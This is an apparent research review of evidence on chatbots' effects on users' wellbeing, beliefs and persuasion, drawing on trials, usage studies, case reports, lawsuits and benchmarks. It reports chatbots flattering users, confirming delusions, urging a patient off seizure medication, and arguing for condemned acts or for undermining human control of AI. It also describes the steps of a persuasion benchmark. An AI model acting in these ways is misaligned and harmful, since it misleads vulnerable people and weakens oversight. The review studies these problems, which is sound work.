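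Kirk and colleagues' experiment gives some reassurance about moderate use. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters with a chatbot almost every day had about the same emotional health as those who had talked to it only once (a difference of 0.01 SD, interval −0.04 to 0.07). The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or many, but they adjusted for starting scores. The frequent users talked for only five to ten minutes on weekdays, much less than the use that probably worries most people, so the result doesn't rule out harm from several hours a day. No experiment here has tested that level of use.

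### Do companion chatbots reduce loneliness?

Studies of loneliness seem to disagree. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that AI companions reduce loneliness. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that students who used Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. The Replika users also had less social anxiety. Teachers were encouraged to talk more with participants and pay attention to their psychological needs, which could have biased the comparison if one group received more of this attention.

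Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no such benefit. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, chance could move the unadjusted difference by almost 0.3 SD either way, so the study couldn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

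Kirk and colleagues also found no benefit from warmth. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into a score for emotional health, and questionnaires on loneliness and social connection into a score for social health. After a month, users of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small differences, which the results of the trial with word games could not.

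Much of the disagreement may come from the studies' different control groups. Kirk and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so any benefit that both provided would cancel out. Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion with another pleasant activity. A study that compares a companion with no new activity is more likely to find a benefit, because the difference then also includes the effects of having a daily routine and expecting to feel better.

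The choice of participants probably affects the results too. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably weren't very lonely, so a companion couldn't reduce their loneliness much. Averages from such a sample are also of little use for understanding people in crisis, whose cases appear in usage records and news reports.

The length of a study explains less, because the students who used Replika reportedly still had an advantage after five months. Early enthusiasm fades, as the mood scores in Kirk and colleagues' experiment show, so a one-week study could make a companion look better than it is. But if fading novelty were the main explanation, the students' advantage should have been among the first to disappear.

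Talking about one's problems did not clearly help either. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD (interval 0.01 to 0.11). Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed policy seemed to have improved, while those who discussed their emotions stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something better. This explanation relies on the comparison with people who had only one conversation, which is weaker evidence because it was not randomised. The reported improvement of 0.09 SD is also not at the centre of its interval (0.08 to 0.25), as it should be, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

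Some people may feel the effects much more than others. Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more. The researchers propose that the desire for connection leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which increases its influence on their social lives.

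This is plausible, but the experiment didn't randomly assign either the desire for connection or the tendency to see Replika as humanlike. The impact was also the participants' own estimate. They rated it on a scale with 4 as the neutral point, and the researchers calculated:

size of impact = distance between the rating and 4

One score measured only the size of Replika's perceived impact, so a person who thought it had helped their marriage a little would get the same score as one who thought it had harmed theirs a little. A separate score recorded whether the impact was helpful or harmful, which is needed to judge whether there is cause for concern.

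The 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat mental-health problems, provides evidence that it helps people who already have symptoms. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows that using Therabot was better than waiting for it, but not that it is as good as a therapist or a self-help course. Part of the improvement could come from regular check-ins or from the belief that treatment had begun, and people on the list may have put off looking for other help. The trial doesn't conflict with the results for companion chatbots, which are built to be pleasant company rather than to treat depression.

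### Flattering advice

Chatbots can also please users by agreeing with them and flattering them, a tendency called sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended.

Sycophancy can easily do harm in personal advice, because the chatbot usually gets only one side of the story. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared advice from sycophantic and non-sycophantic models. Participants who received the sycophantic advice were less willing to try to repair a conflict with another person. The effect was not limited to people who were vulnerable or unfamiliar with technology. Because this finding is about intentions, the effect on behavior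 could be smaller.

A fall in willingness to repair a conflict isn't always harmful, since someone whose flatmate has stolen from them may be right not to apologise. But the researchers also found that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, which makes it more likely that users were deciding on poorer information. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests a simple mechanism. For example, a user asks whether she was right to be angry with her sister, and the chatbot discusses her anger but not how her sister saw the situation.

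Users nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to return to it. Participants in the conspiracy experiments likewise rated the arguments of the chatbot that took their side as stronger. These preferences give companies a reason to keep some sycophancy. Training can also encourage it without anyone intending to, because part of post-training usually rewards replies that people prefer, and people judge those replies in short, separate interactions.

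Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings exaggerate the long-term appeal of a warm manner. The warm versions' advantage in engagement was 11 points after one session but only four after the twentieth. Warmth differs from sycophancy, since a friendly chatbot can disagree, and nobody has shown that the appeal of agreement fades at the same rate. But testing both over several weeks would at least show companies what their regular users think.

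### Flattery and persuasion

If people like and trust a sycophantic chatbot, it might also change their opinions more easily. *The AI's Poker Face* tested this in spoken conversations with GPT-4o. The 616 British participants rated their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). In two groups, the chatbot was told to maintain one of these positions, and in a third it had no assigned position. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views instead of talking to the chatbot.

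The chatbot assigned the position that feminism has not gone far enough moved opinion 0.96 points towards that position, compared with the control group. The one assigned the opposite position moved opinion 0.38 points towards its own. The chatbot with no assigned position moved opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which suggests that the model already leaned that way. On a 0–100 scale, the largest effect would be 9.6 points, about the same as the average in the *Science* study of written conversations. Speaking is slower than sending text, but a ten-minute spoken conversation was evidently still long enough to have a large effect.

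The researchers then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check the transcripts for sycophancy. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot agreed with the user's opinion or softened its objections so much that the opinion went effectively unchallenged. This applied to 98% of conversations in which the chatbot had no assigned position and about 87% of the others.

*The AI's Poker Face* found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. The estimate was −0.05 points on the 0–10 scale, but its standard error implies an interval from about −0.5 to 0.4. The interval is wide because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. Sycophancy could have had an effect half as large as the strongest persuasive effect without the study detecting it. The researchers also didn't randomly assign sycophancy, so the conversations without it may have differed in other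 ways, such as how forcefully the user argued.

A flattering chatbot might strengthen people's existing views on feminism, moving supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and an average could hide these changes because they would cancel out. The researchers checked whether the effect differed by starting opinion and found no difference, but the small number of conversations without sycophancy limits this test too.

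A more likely reason why one position was more persuasive is that the chatbot argued the two positions differently. When it held that feminism has not gone far enough, it introduced evidence in 98% of conversations and usually addressed users' reasons, even when users disagreed with it. When it held the opposite position, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of users who disagreed, and more often hedged or changed the subject. This fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly with facts, but again the researchers only observed these differences.

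The experiments on advice, in which sycophancy did influence people, measured a different kind of change. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister already has a view of who was right, and agreement can make her less willing to reconsider it. Agreement doesn't supply the reasons needed to move someone to a new position on feminism. Most people have also heard both sides of the debate about feminism, whereas a chatbot may be the only one they consult about a quarrel. The advice experiments are the stronger evidence that sycophancy has an effect, because they compared models that differed in how sycophantic they were.

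In sycophantic spoken conversations, participants felt better, felt that the chatbot agreed with them more and found it more persuasive. But they rated the chatbot about equally persuasive whichever position it took, although one position shifted their opinions two and a half times as far as the other. Users' ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness may mostly reflect how agreeable they found it.

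## Usage records and case reports

The experiments on emotions mostly followed volunteers who used a chatbot for a few minutes a day. Companies have records of everyone else, including people who write to a chatbot for hours every night or during a crisis. Doctors and courts later see a few of those people. This evidence covers situations that researchers could not ethically create. But it has no control group, so it is much better for describing what happens in conversations than for showing what chatbots cause.

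### How companies study conversations

Companies use a language model to read users' private conversations because few users would want staff to read them, and there are millions, too many for people to read. Researchers describe a pattern, such as a user asking the chatbot's permission for everyday decisions, and the model judges whether each conversation fits. A program that sorts text this way is called a classifier. The researchers see totals and summaries without personal details.

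A good classifier can show how often a pattern appears and in what kind of conversation, but not whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or emotions. Suppose a user writes that his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot agrees. He may have believed this for ten years, or the chatbot may have given him the idea the night before, in a conversation that the classifier scored separately.

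Simpler usage figures have the same weakness. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours on it without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of these teenagers would have stopped without the reminder, though OpenAI offers the figure as a sign that its safeguards work.

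### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In the most detailed public study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

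They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her belief. It might press her to accept that economic needs matter more than the forest, which would distort her judgement. Or she might value the forest but let the chatbot write her a public comment that doesn't express her view.

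A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

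| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Share rated severe | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

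The last column also includes conversations rated moderate, so it would be wrong to conclude that most severe conversations led to a false belief.

A rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300, or some 1,140 in the sample. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate 76,000 severe cases of potential belief distortion daily. This assumes that Claude's rate in one December week also holds for other models and users, which they doubt. The 0.076% also includes cases of fabricated information, so it isn't a rate of delusions. However, outright fabrication was rare in the conversations rated moderate or severe that the researchers examined. Most often, Claude had agreed with something the user already believed.

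The accuracy of the ratings is hard to judge. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a generous test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "moderate" would pass whenever a human rated the conversation mild, moderate or severe. There were also some obvious errors. When the researchers looked for users who treated Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", many of the conversations they got were ones in which users made Claude call *them* master.

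### Where these conversations cluster

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential distortion, at about 8%. The rate was about 5% for both society and culture and health and wellness. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, but its rate was below 1%. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss a marriage.

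Users usually took an active part. Most conversations that could distort beliefs escalated in the same way. The user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude agreed, and the user built a larger theory on the answer. In the most extreme groups, Claude agreed that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user, or that the user was a prophet. People who asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages usually kept asking the same kind of question about the next argument or text, without escalating.

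Some users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed the theory when the conversation ended. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These records come closest to showing influence. Sharma and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but false alarms by the classifier would inflate the rates.

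### Users often rated these conversations highly

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions received a thumbs up more often than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate failed code more harshly than relationship advice.

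Ratings were much lower when the transcript showed that a user's judgement or action had actually been distorted, probably because the signs of this often included regret. But conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings. Someone who has just accepted a conspiracy theory feels informed, so thumbs-down ratings are a poor way to detect false beliefs.

The ratings are consistent with the experiments on flattering advice, in which people preferred the sycophantic model. They are weaker evidence, though, because users were not randomly assigned more or less agreeable answers. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that companies use during post-training to score replies by how much people would like them. Using it to select Claude's replies did not much change how common distorting replies were. The test used 360 artificial prompts,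 so it may not represent ordinary use, but it suggests that training on such scores won't remove the problem by itself.

The share of rated conversations with these patterns rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but a new model would be more likely to cause a sudden jump than the gradual increase seen here. As models improve, fewer people may leave ratings about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

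### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published estimates of people, not conversations. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious distress. Platformer put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, which gives:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with signs of suicidal planning or intent

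| Signs in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap and don't add up to 2.96 million people. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

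OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the percentages. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still multiplied the 0.15% from October 2025 by a newer count of 900 million users to get 1.35 million. The true rate may have changed since October 2025, because ChatGPT has new models and probably a different mix of users.

OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that broke the company's guidelines for such conversations. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures describe the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI did not report whether users were better off.

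### Why background rates matter

A number like 1.2 million is alarming, but it can't show by itself that ChatGPT harms anyone. Researchers would have to compare it with the number of similar people who would have been suicidal without ChatGPT.

Counting is already difficult when a condition is rare. In an invented example, 1,000 out of every million users really do write about suicidal plans. The classifier finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else:

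(1,000 × 0.80) + (999,000 × 0.0007) ≈ 1,500 people, or 0.15%

Almost half of the users the classifier flags are not suicidal, even though it correctly classifies 99.93% of users who aren't. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote but reports neither of the error rates needed to correct the estimate.

The weekly figure is also hard to compare with surveys, which usually ask about a whole year. The share of users showing these signs over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed them every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they were different people every week. In American government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% say they made a plan. Both figures fall within that range, so OpenAI's estimate is compatible with users being at higher, lower or ordinary risk.

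Even a clearly higher rate among users wouldn't show that chatbots are the cause, because of possible reverse causation. Distress may lead people to use a chatbot, as may have happened with the heavy users in the trial of text and voice. Someone who is awake at three in the morning and can't afford a therapist has an obvious reason to open ChatGPT.

An ordinary rate of crises among users wouldn't show that the product is harmless either. A chatbot could help some users out of a crisis and make things worse for others without changing the total. Averages can't reveal these opposing effects, and detecting rare harms would require much larger trials than anyone has run.

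### Heavy users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier OpenAI analysis, looked more closely at the people who use ChatGPT most. It ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Some classifiers checked for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence, and others for specific behaviour, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

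The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users", whom they followed from then on. Among about 6,000 of these users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

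Emotional use was therefore concentrated in a small group, even among unusually heavy users. We can learn very little about this group from typical users, and a study with a few hundred ordinary participants might include hardly any of its members.

In a preliminary set of almost 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional engagement were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. People choose when to speak and when to type, so this difference does not show that voice makes people emotional. The four-week trial that assigned voice or text at random found no significant effect on loneliness or dependence.

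Phang and colleagues also tracked individual heavy users over time. For most, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed level or fell, while for a small number it rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a divorce, caused a rise. The falls may not be due to the chatbot either, because people entered the group on a day when they had used voice mode exceptionally heavily, and someone selected at a peak will tend to return to normal whatever the chatbot does.

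A survey of 4,076 users found only small differences between heavy users and a random comparison group. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups. People who held this view also showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. However, the survey included only people who answered a pop-up on the website, and voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

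### Political answers with memory on and off

Researchers outside AI companies can't search everyone's conversations, but they can ask users for access to their accounts. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) did this with 160 ChatGPT users in five US states that had competitive Senate races, from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections.

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations when it answers a new question. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each participant's account four times, twice with this memory feature on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the government's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether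 memory was on.

ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so answers with memory on and off would differ somewhat by chance. Asking twice with each setting shows how large this chance difference is. Answers with different settings differed by 0.12 SD more than answers with the same setting, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's party. Democrats' answers moved 0.11 SD in the Democratic direction and Republicans' moved 0.08 SD in the Republican direction, although the Republican shift on its own could be due to chance. The pattern was barely visible in individual answers, where memory moved an answer at least one point closer to the participant's party in 19% of cases and at least one point further away in 14%.

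The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from emphasis, since the tone and the political leaning of the cited websites stayed the same. For Democrats, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% when memory was turned on. Naming order is useful support for the ratings because it can be counted without an AI judge.

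This audit is stronger evidence of causation than the other usage studies because the researchers changed the memory setting themselves. It shows that memory changed ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers didn't measure whether participants' opinions changed. The 0.10 SD can't be compared with the 0.034 SD in Kalla's field experiment because the first is based on variation in ChatGPT's answers and the second on variation in people's attitudes.

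Kalla's experiment could not detect any slant that ordinary chatbots already have. Preliminary results from Princeton suggest that such a slant exists but is very small, and that it would push Democrats and Republicans apart instead of moving everyone in one direction. These results may understate how far ChatGPT adapts to its user, because it can often access the user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

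### Clinical cases

A case report is a doctor's account of one patient. It can establish the order of events and suggest how a chatbot might have contributed, especially if the patient's chat log survives. It can't show how common the problem is or what would have happened without the chatbot. Several recent reports describe people who developed delusions, which are fixed false beliefs, while using a chatbot heavily.

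*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had started using a chatbot before the crisis, and her phone contained thousands of messages with it, going back three months. It had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. These replies resembled her delusions, so it is plausible that the chatbot influenced her. But she also had a fever and a racing heart, and a physical illness can cause confusion and hallucinations.

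*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis, a loss of touch with reality, and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His heavy chatbot use can hardly explain an illness that was already under way, but it might have made recovery harder. He might also have withdrawn to the chatbot because the treatment wasn't working.

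In a third case, doctors attributed the mania and psychosis of a man in his thirties to a substance. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes excerpts from his conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The substance alone could explain the episode, but whatever the cause, a patient may refuse treatment if a chatbot tells him his doctors are wrong.

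Prior illness isn't always so easy to identify. Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could bring back her dead brother through a digital version of him. ChatGPT told her, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." Grief might have made her vulnerable, but ChatGPT did not correct her belief in this reply.

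### How a delusion might grow in conversation

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, has proposed the best-known explanation of these cases. His group examined 17 of them from media reports. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes three recurring beliefs among the users: that they had discovered a hidden truth about reality, that the AI was conscious or divine, or that it loved them.

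Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, use the term "delusion co-creation" for a process in which a user mentions an unusual idea and the chatbot accepts it and adds detail. The user treats the reply as independent confirmation and returns with a bolder version. A sycophantic chatbot may continue like this for weeks, while a friend would probably object or change the subject at some point. The paper limits its claim mainly to people already vulnerable to psychosis, according to an extract in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*.

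The group's preprint, *Delusions by design?*, also proposes safeguards. While well, a patient could write instructions for how the chatbot should respond to early signs of a relapse. The chatbot could also check in from time to time and direct the patient to help if necessary. This assumes that people will keep using the chatbot that has those instructions during an episode, instead of switching to one without them.

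The explanation fits the Claude study, where users who asked for confirmation often got it and then built on it. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose a similar interaction between a vulnerable user and a chatbot that flatters or makes things up.

In some cases, the chatbot probably supplied the content of a delusion that would have formed anyway. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for more than a century, and more recently have believed that websites or satellites were controlling them. But unlike a satellite, a chatbot replies to the user, and one that agrees with a delusion could strengthen it or delay treatment even if it didn't start it.

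Researchers can test how chatbots contribute to this process without putting anyone at risk, by giving models long conversations that contain delusional beliefs. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) did this and found that some models adopted the view that had built up in the conversation, while others used the extra context to recognise the problem and respond more safely. Agreement with delusions is therefore avoidable, but such tests can't show how the replies affect real people.

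### How common are these cases?

Case reports can't show how often chatbot use affects people, because doctors publish striking cases, journalists report those that families bring to them, and neither writes about patients whose chatbot use made no difference.

Collections of cases can also look more substantial than they are. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers its evidence by case, but "Case 21" is a commentary about people at risk of psychosis in general and "Case 22" is a review of other research, so neither is a patient. The same well-known person may also appear in several collections.

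Medical records are a less selective source. Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University Hospital and his colleagues searched the records of thousands of Danish psychiatric patients and found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders, according to PsyPost. Such a search probably misses many cases, because it finds only what doctors asked about and wrote down. It also relies on the doctor's impression that the chatbot made things worse. PsyPost reported earlier that Østergaard has called for verified case reports, interviews with patients and closely monitored experiments that vary the chatbot's behaviour.

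### Suicides and the lawsuits

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist named Harry, and her family discovered the log of nearly 1,800 pages months after her death. NPR reports that neither her parents nor her human therapist had known how bad things were. Her case suggests that a chatbot can put users at risk even when it gives no bad advice, because a person who can tell it everything may feel less need to tell someone who could intervene. But without ChatGPT, she might have told nobody at all.

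Other families have sued. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that a companion chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an intense emotional and sexualised relationship and that the company failed to protect him. He died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

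Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT won his trust over several months and then encouraged and assisted his suicide. His father says that Adam mentioned suicide roughly 250 to 270 times in seven months and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,300 times. The content and timing of the messages matter far more than these counts, which don't distinguish replies that urged him to get help from replies that discouraged it. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*.

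IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three further suits that lawyers filed in San Francisco in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide, and the other two allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, at least 13 lawsuits involve GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update in 2025. OpenAI has since retired the model. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

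Thirteen lawsuits can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Among hundreds of millions of users, some people would die by suicide in any year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have mentioned their distress to a chatbot. But most families who lose someone never see the chat log or go to court, so the number of lawsuits could also be far below the number of deaths in which a chatbot played a part.

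Suicide rarely has a single cause, so it is hard to say what one influence contributed. The chain of events is easier to check in a case about medication. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine and urged her not to tell her doctors. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If the chat log supports the family's claims, there would be separate evidence for the advice, her acting on it, and the physical effect. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered the suit in court when it was reported.

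A court also asks a narrower question than a scientist would. It decides whether a company's conduct contributed to a particular death and whether the company should have prevented it, and the answer can be yes even if the product helps most users. Trials could still produce useful evidence, because courts can force companies to hand over internal records and complete transcripts. A settlement usually keeps that material private.

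## Benchmarks for persuasion and manipulation

Developers and outside researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. They do so because a developer needs evidence before deciding whether to release a model, and again a few months later for the next one, while case reports and lawsuits come after the harm. Experiments with thousands of paid participants are slow and expensive to repeat, and it would be unethical to test on real people whether a chatbot can recruit them to a terrorist group.

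A benchmark can measure whether a model tries to persuade or manipulate people, or whether it succeeds, but a transcript can show only the attempt. A model that refuses to promote terrorism might be very good at it if it tried, while a model that readily tries might convince nobody. Attempts matter by themselves on extreme topics, because even a tiny success rate could do serious harm, but they reveal little on ordinary policy questions, since almost every model will argue a case when asked.

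### An automated test, step by step

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures only attempts. Kowal and Timm work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The test works like this:

1. The researchers take one of 600 statements. There are 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone condemns, such as torture.
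2. GPT-4o plays a user who rejects the statement, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. It writes an opening message explaining its view.
3. The model under test, which has instructions to persuade this user, replies. The conversation continues for three rounds.
4. GPT-4o, now acting as a judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the latest reply is an attempt to persuade. A smaller model checks for refusals.
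5. The researchers calculate the share of attempts in each category.

A run takes between 10 and 30 minutes. To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of replies themselves, and the judge agreed with their majority 84% of the time. Two labellers can also agree by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. The reported kappa of 0.66 implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement:

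(0.84 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.66

This is reasonably good, especially since the sample deliberately included many difficult cases. But the judge could only tell whether there was an attempt to persuade. When the researchers asked it to rate the strength of persuasion on a 100-point scale, it did little better than guessing.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 conversations about acts that almost everyone condemns, but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safety training had apparently addressed requests to assist a crime much more than requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

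FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about these results, and reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the companies' next models made far fewer such attempts. Google's improvement did not last. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the condemned acts, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, compared with 35% of the time for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running this test before each release would reveal such a reversal to the developer.

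A single score can still mislead, because a model's behaviour can vary with its settings and the topic. Gemini 3 Pro made attempts in about 90% of these conversations on its low reasoning setting but only about 25% on high. Good behaviour on extreme topics also doesn't carry over to milder ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control only 15% to 20% of the time. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that most leading models would promote a conspiracy theory when told to.

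The test also measures obedience to an instruction, so it can't show whether a model would start persuading people on its own. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removed the instruction and altered a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make it more "evil", sycophantic or prone to making things up. None of the altered versions argued for the condemned acts, and on other topics they tried to persuade about as often as the unaltered model did. This is mildly reassuring, but results from such a small model are weak evidence about the leading ones.

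### Simulated users are not like people

The simulated user in FAR.AI's test only has to give the model something to respond to. Other benchmarks check whether the simulated user changed its mind, so their results depend heavily on how the researchers built that user. With the same model, one persuasion method succeeded 37% of the time on *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a benchmark with more detailed simulated users, and 89% to 100% of the time on three other benchmarks.

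In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people. They asked human participants for their belief after every chatbot message, instead of only at the beginning and end. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their beliefs. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early, then partly returned to their original beliefs.

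Ordinary simulated users, which are language models told to play a person, behaved strangely. In one pair of conversations, GPT-5 raised a simulated user's support for giving felons the vote from 1 to 93 out of 100. In the other, the user started at 99 and GPT-5 argued against it, but the user's support did not change.

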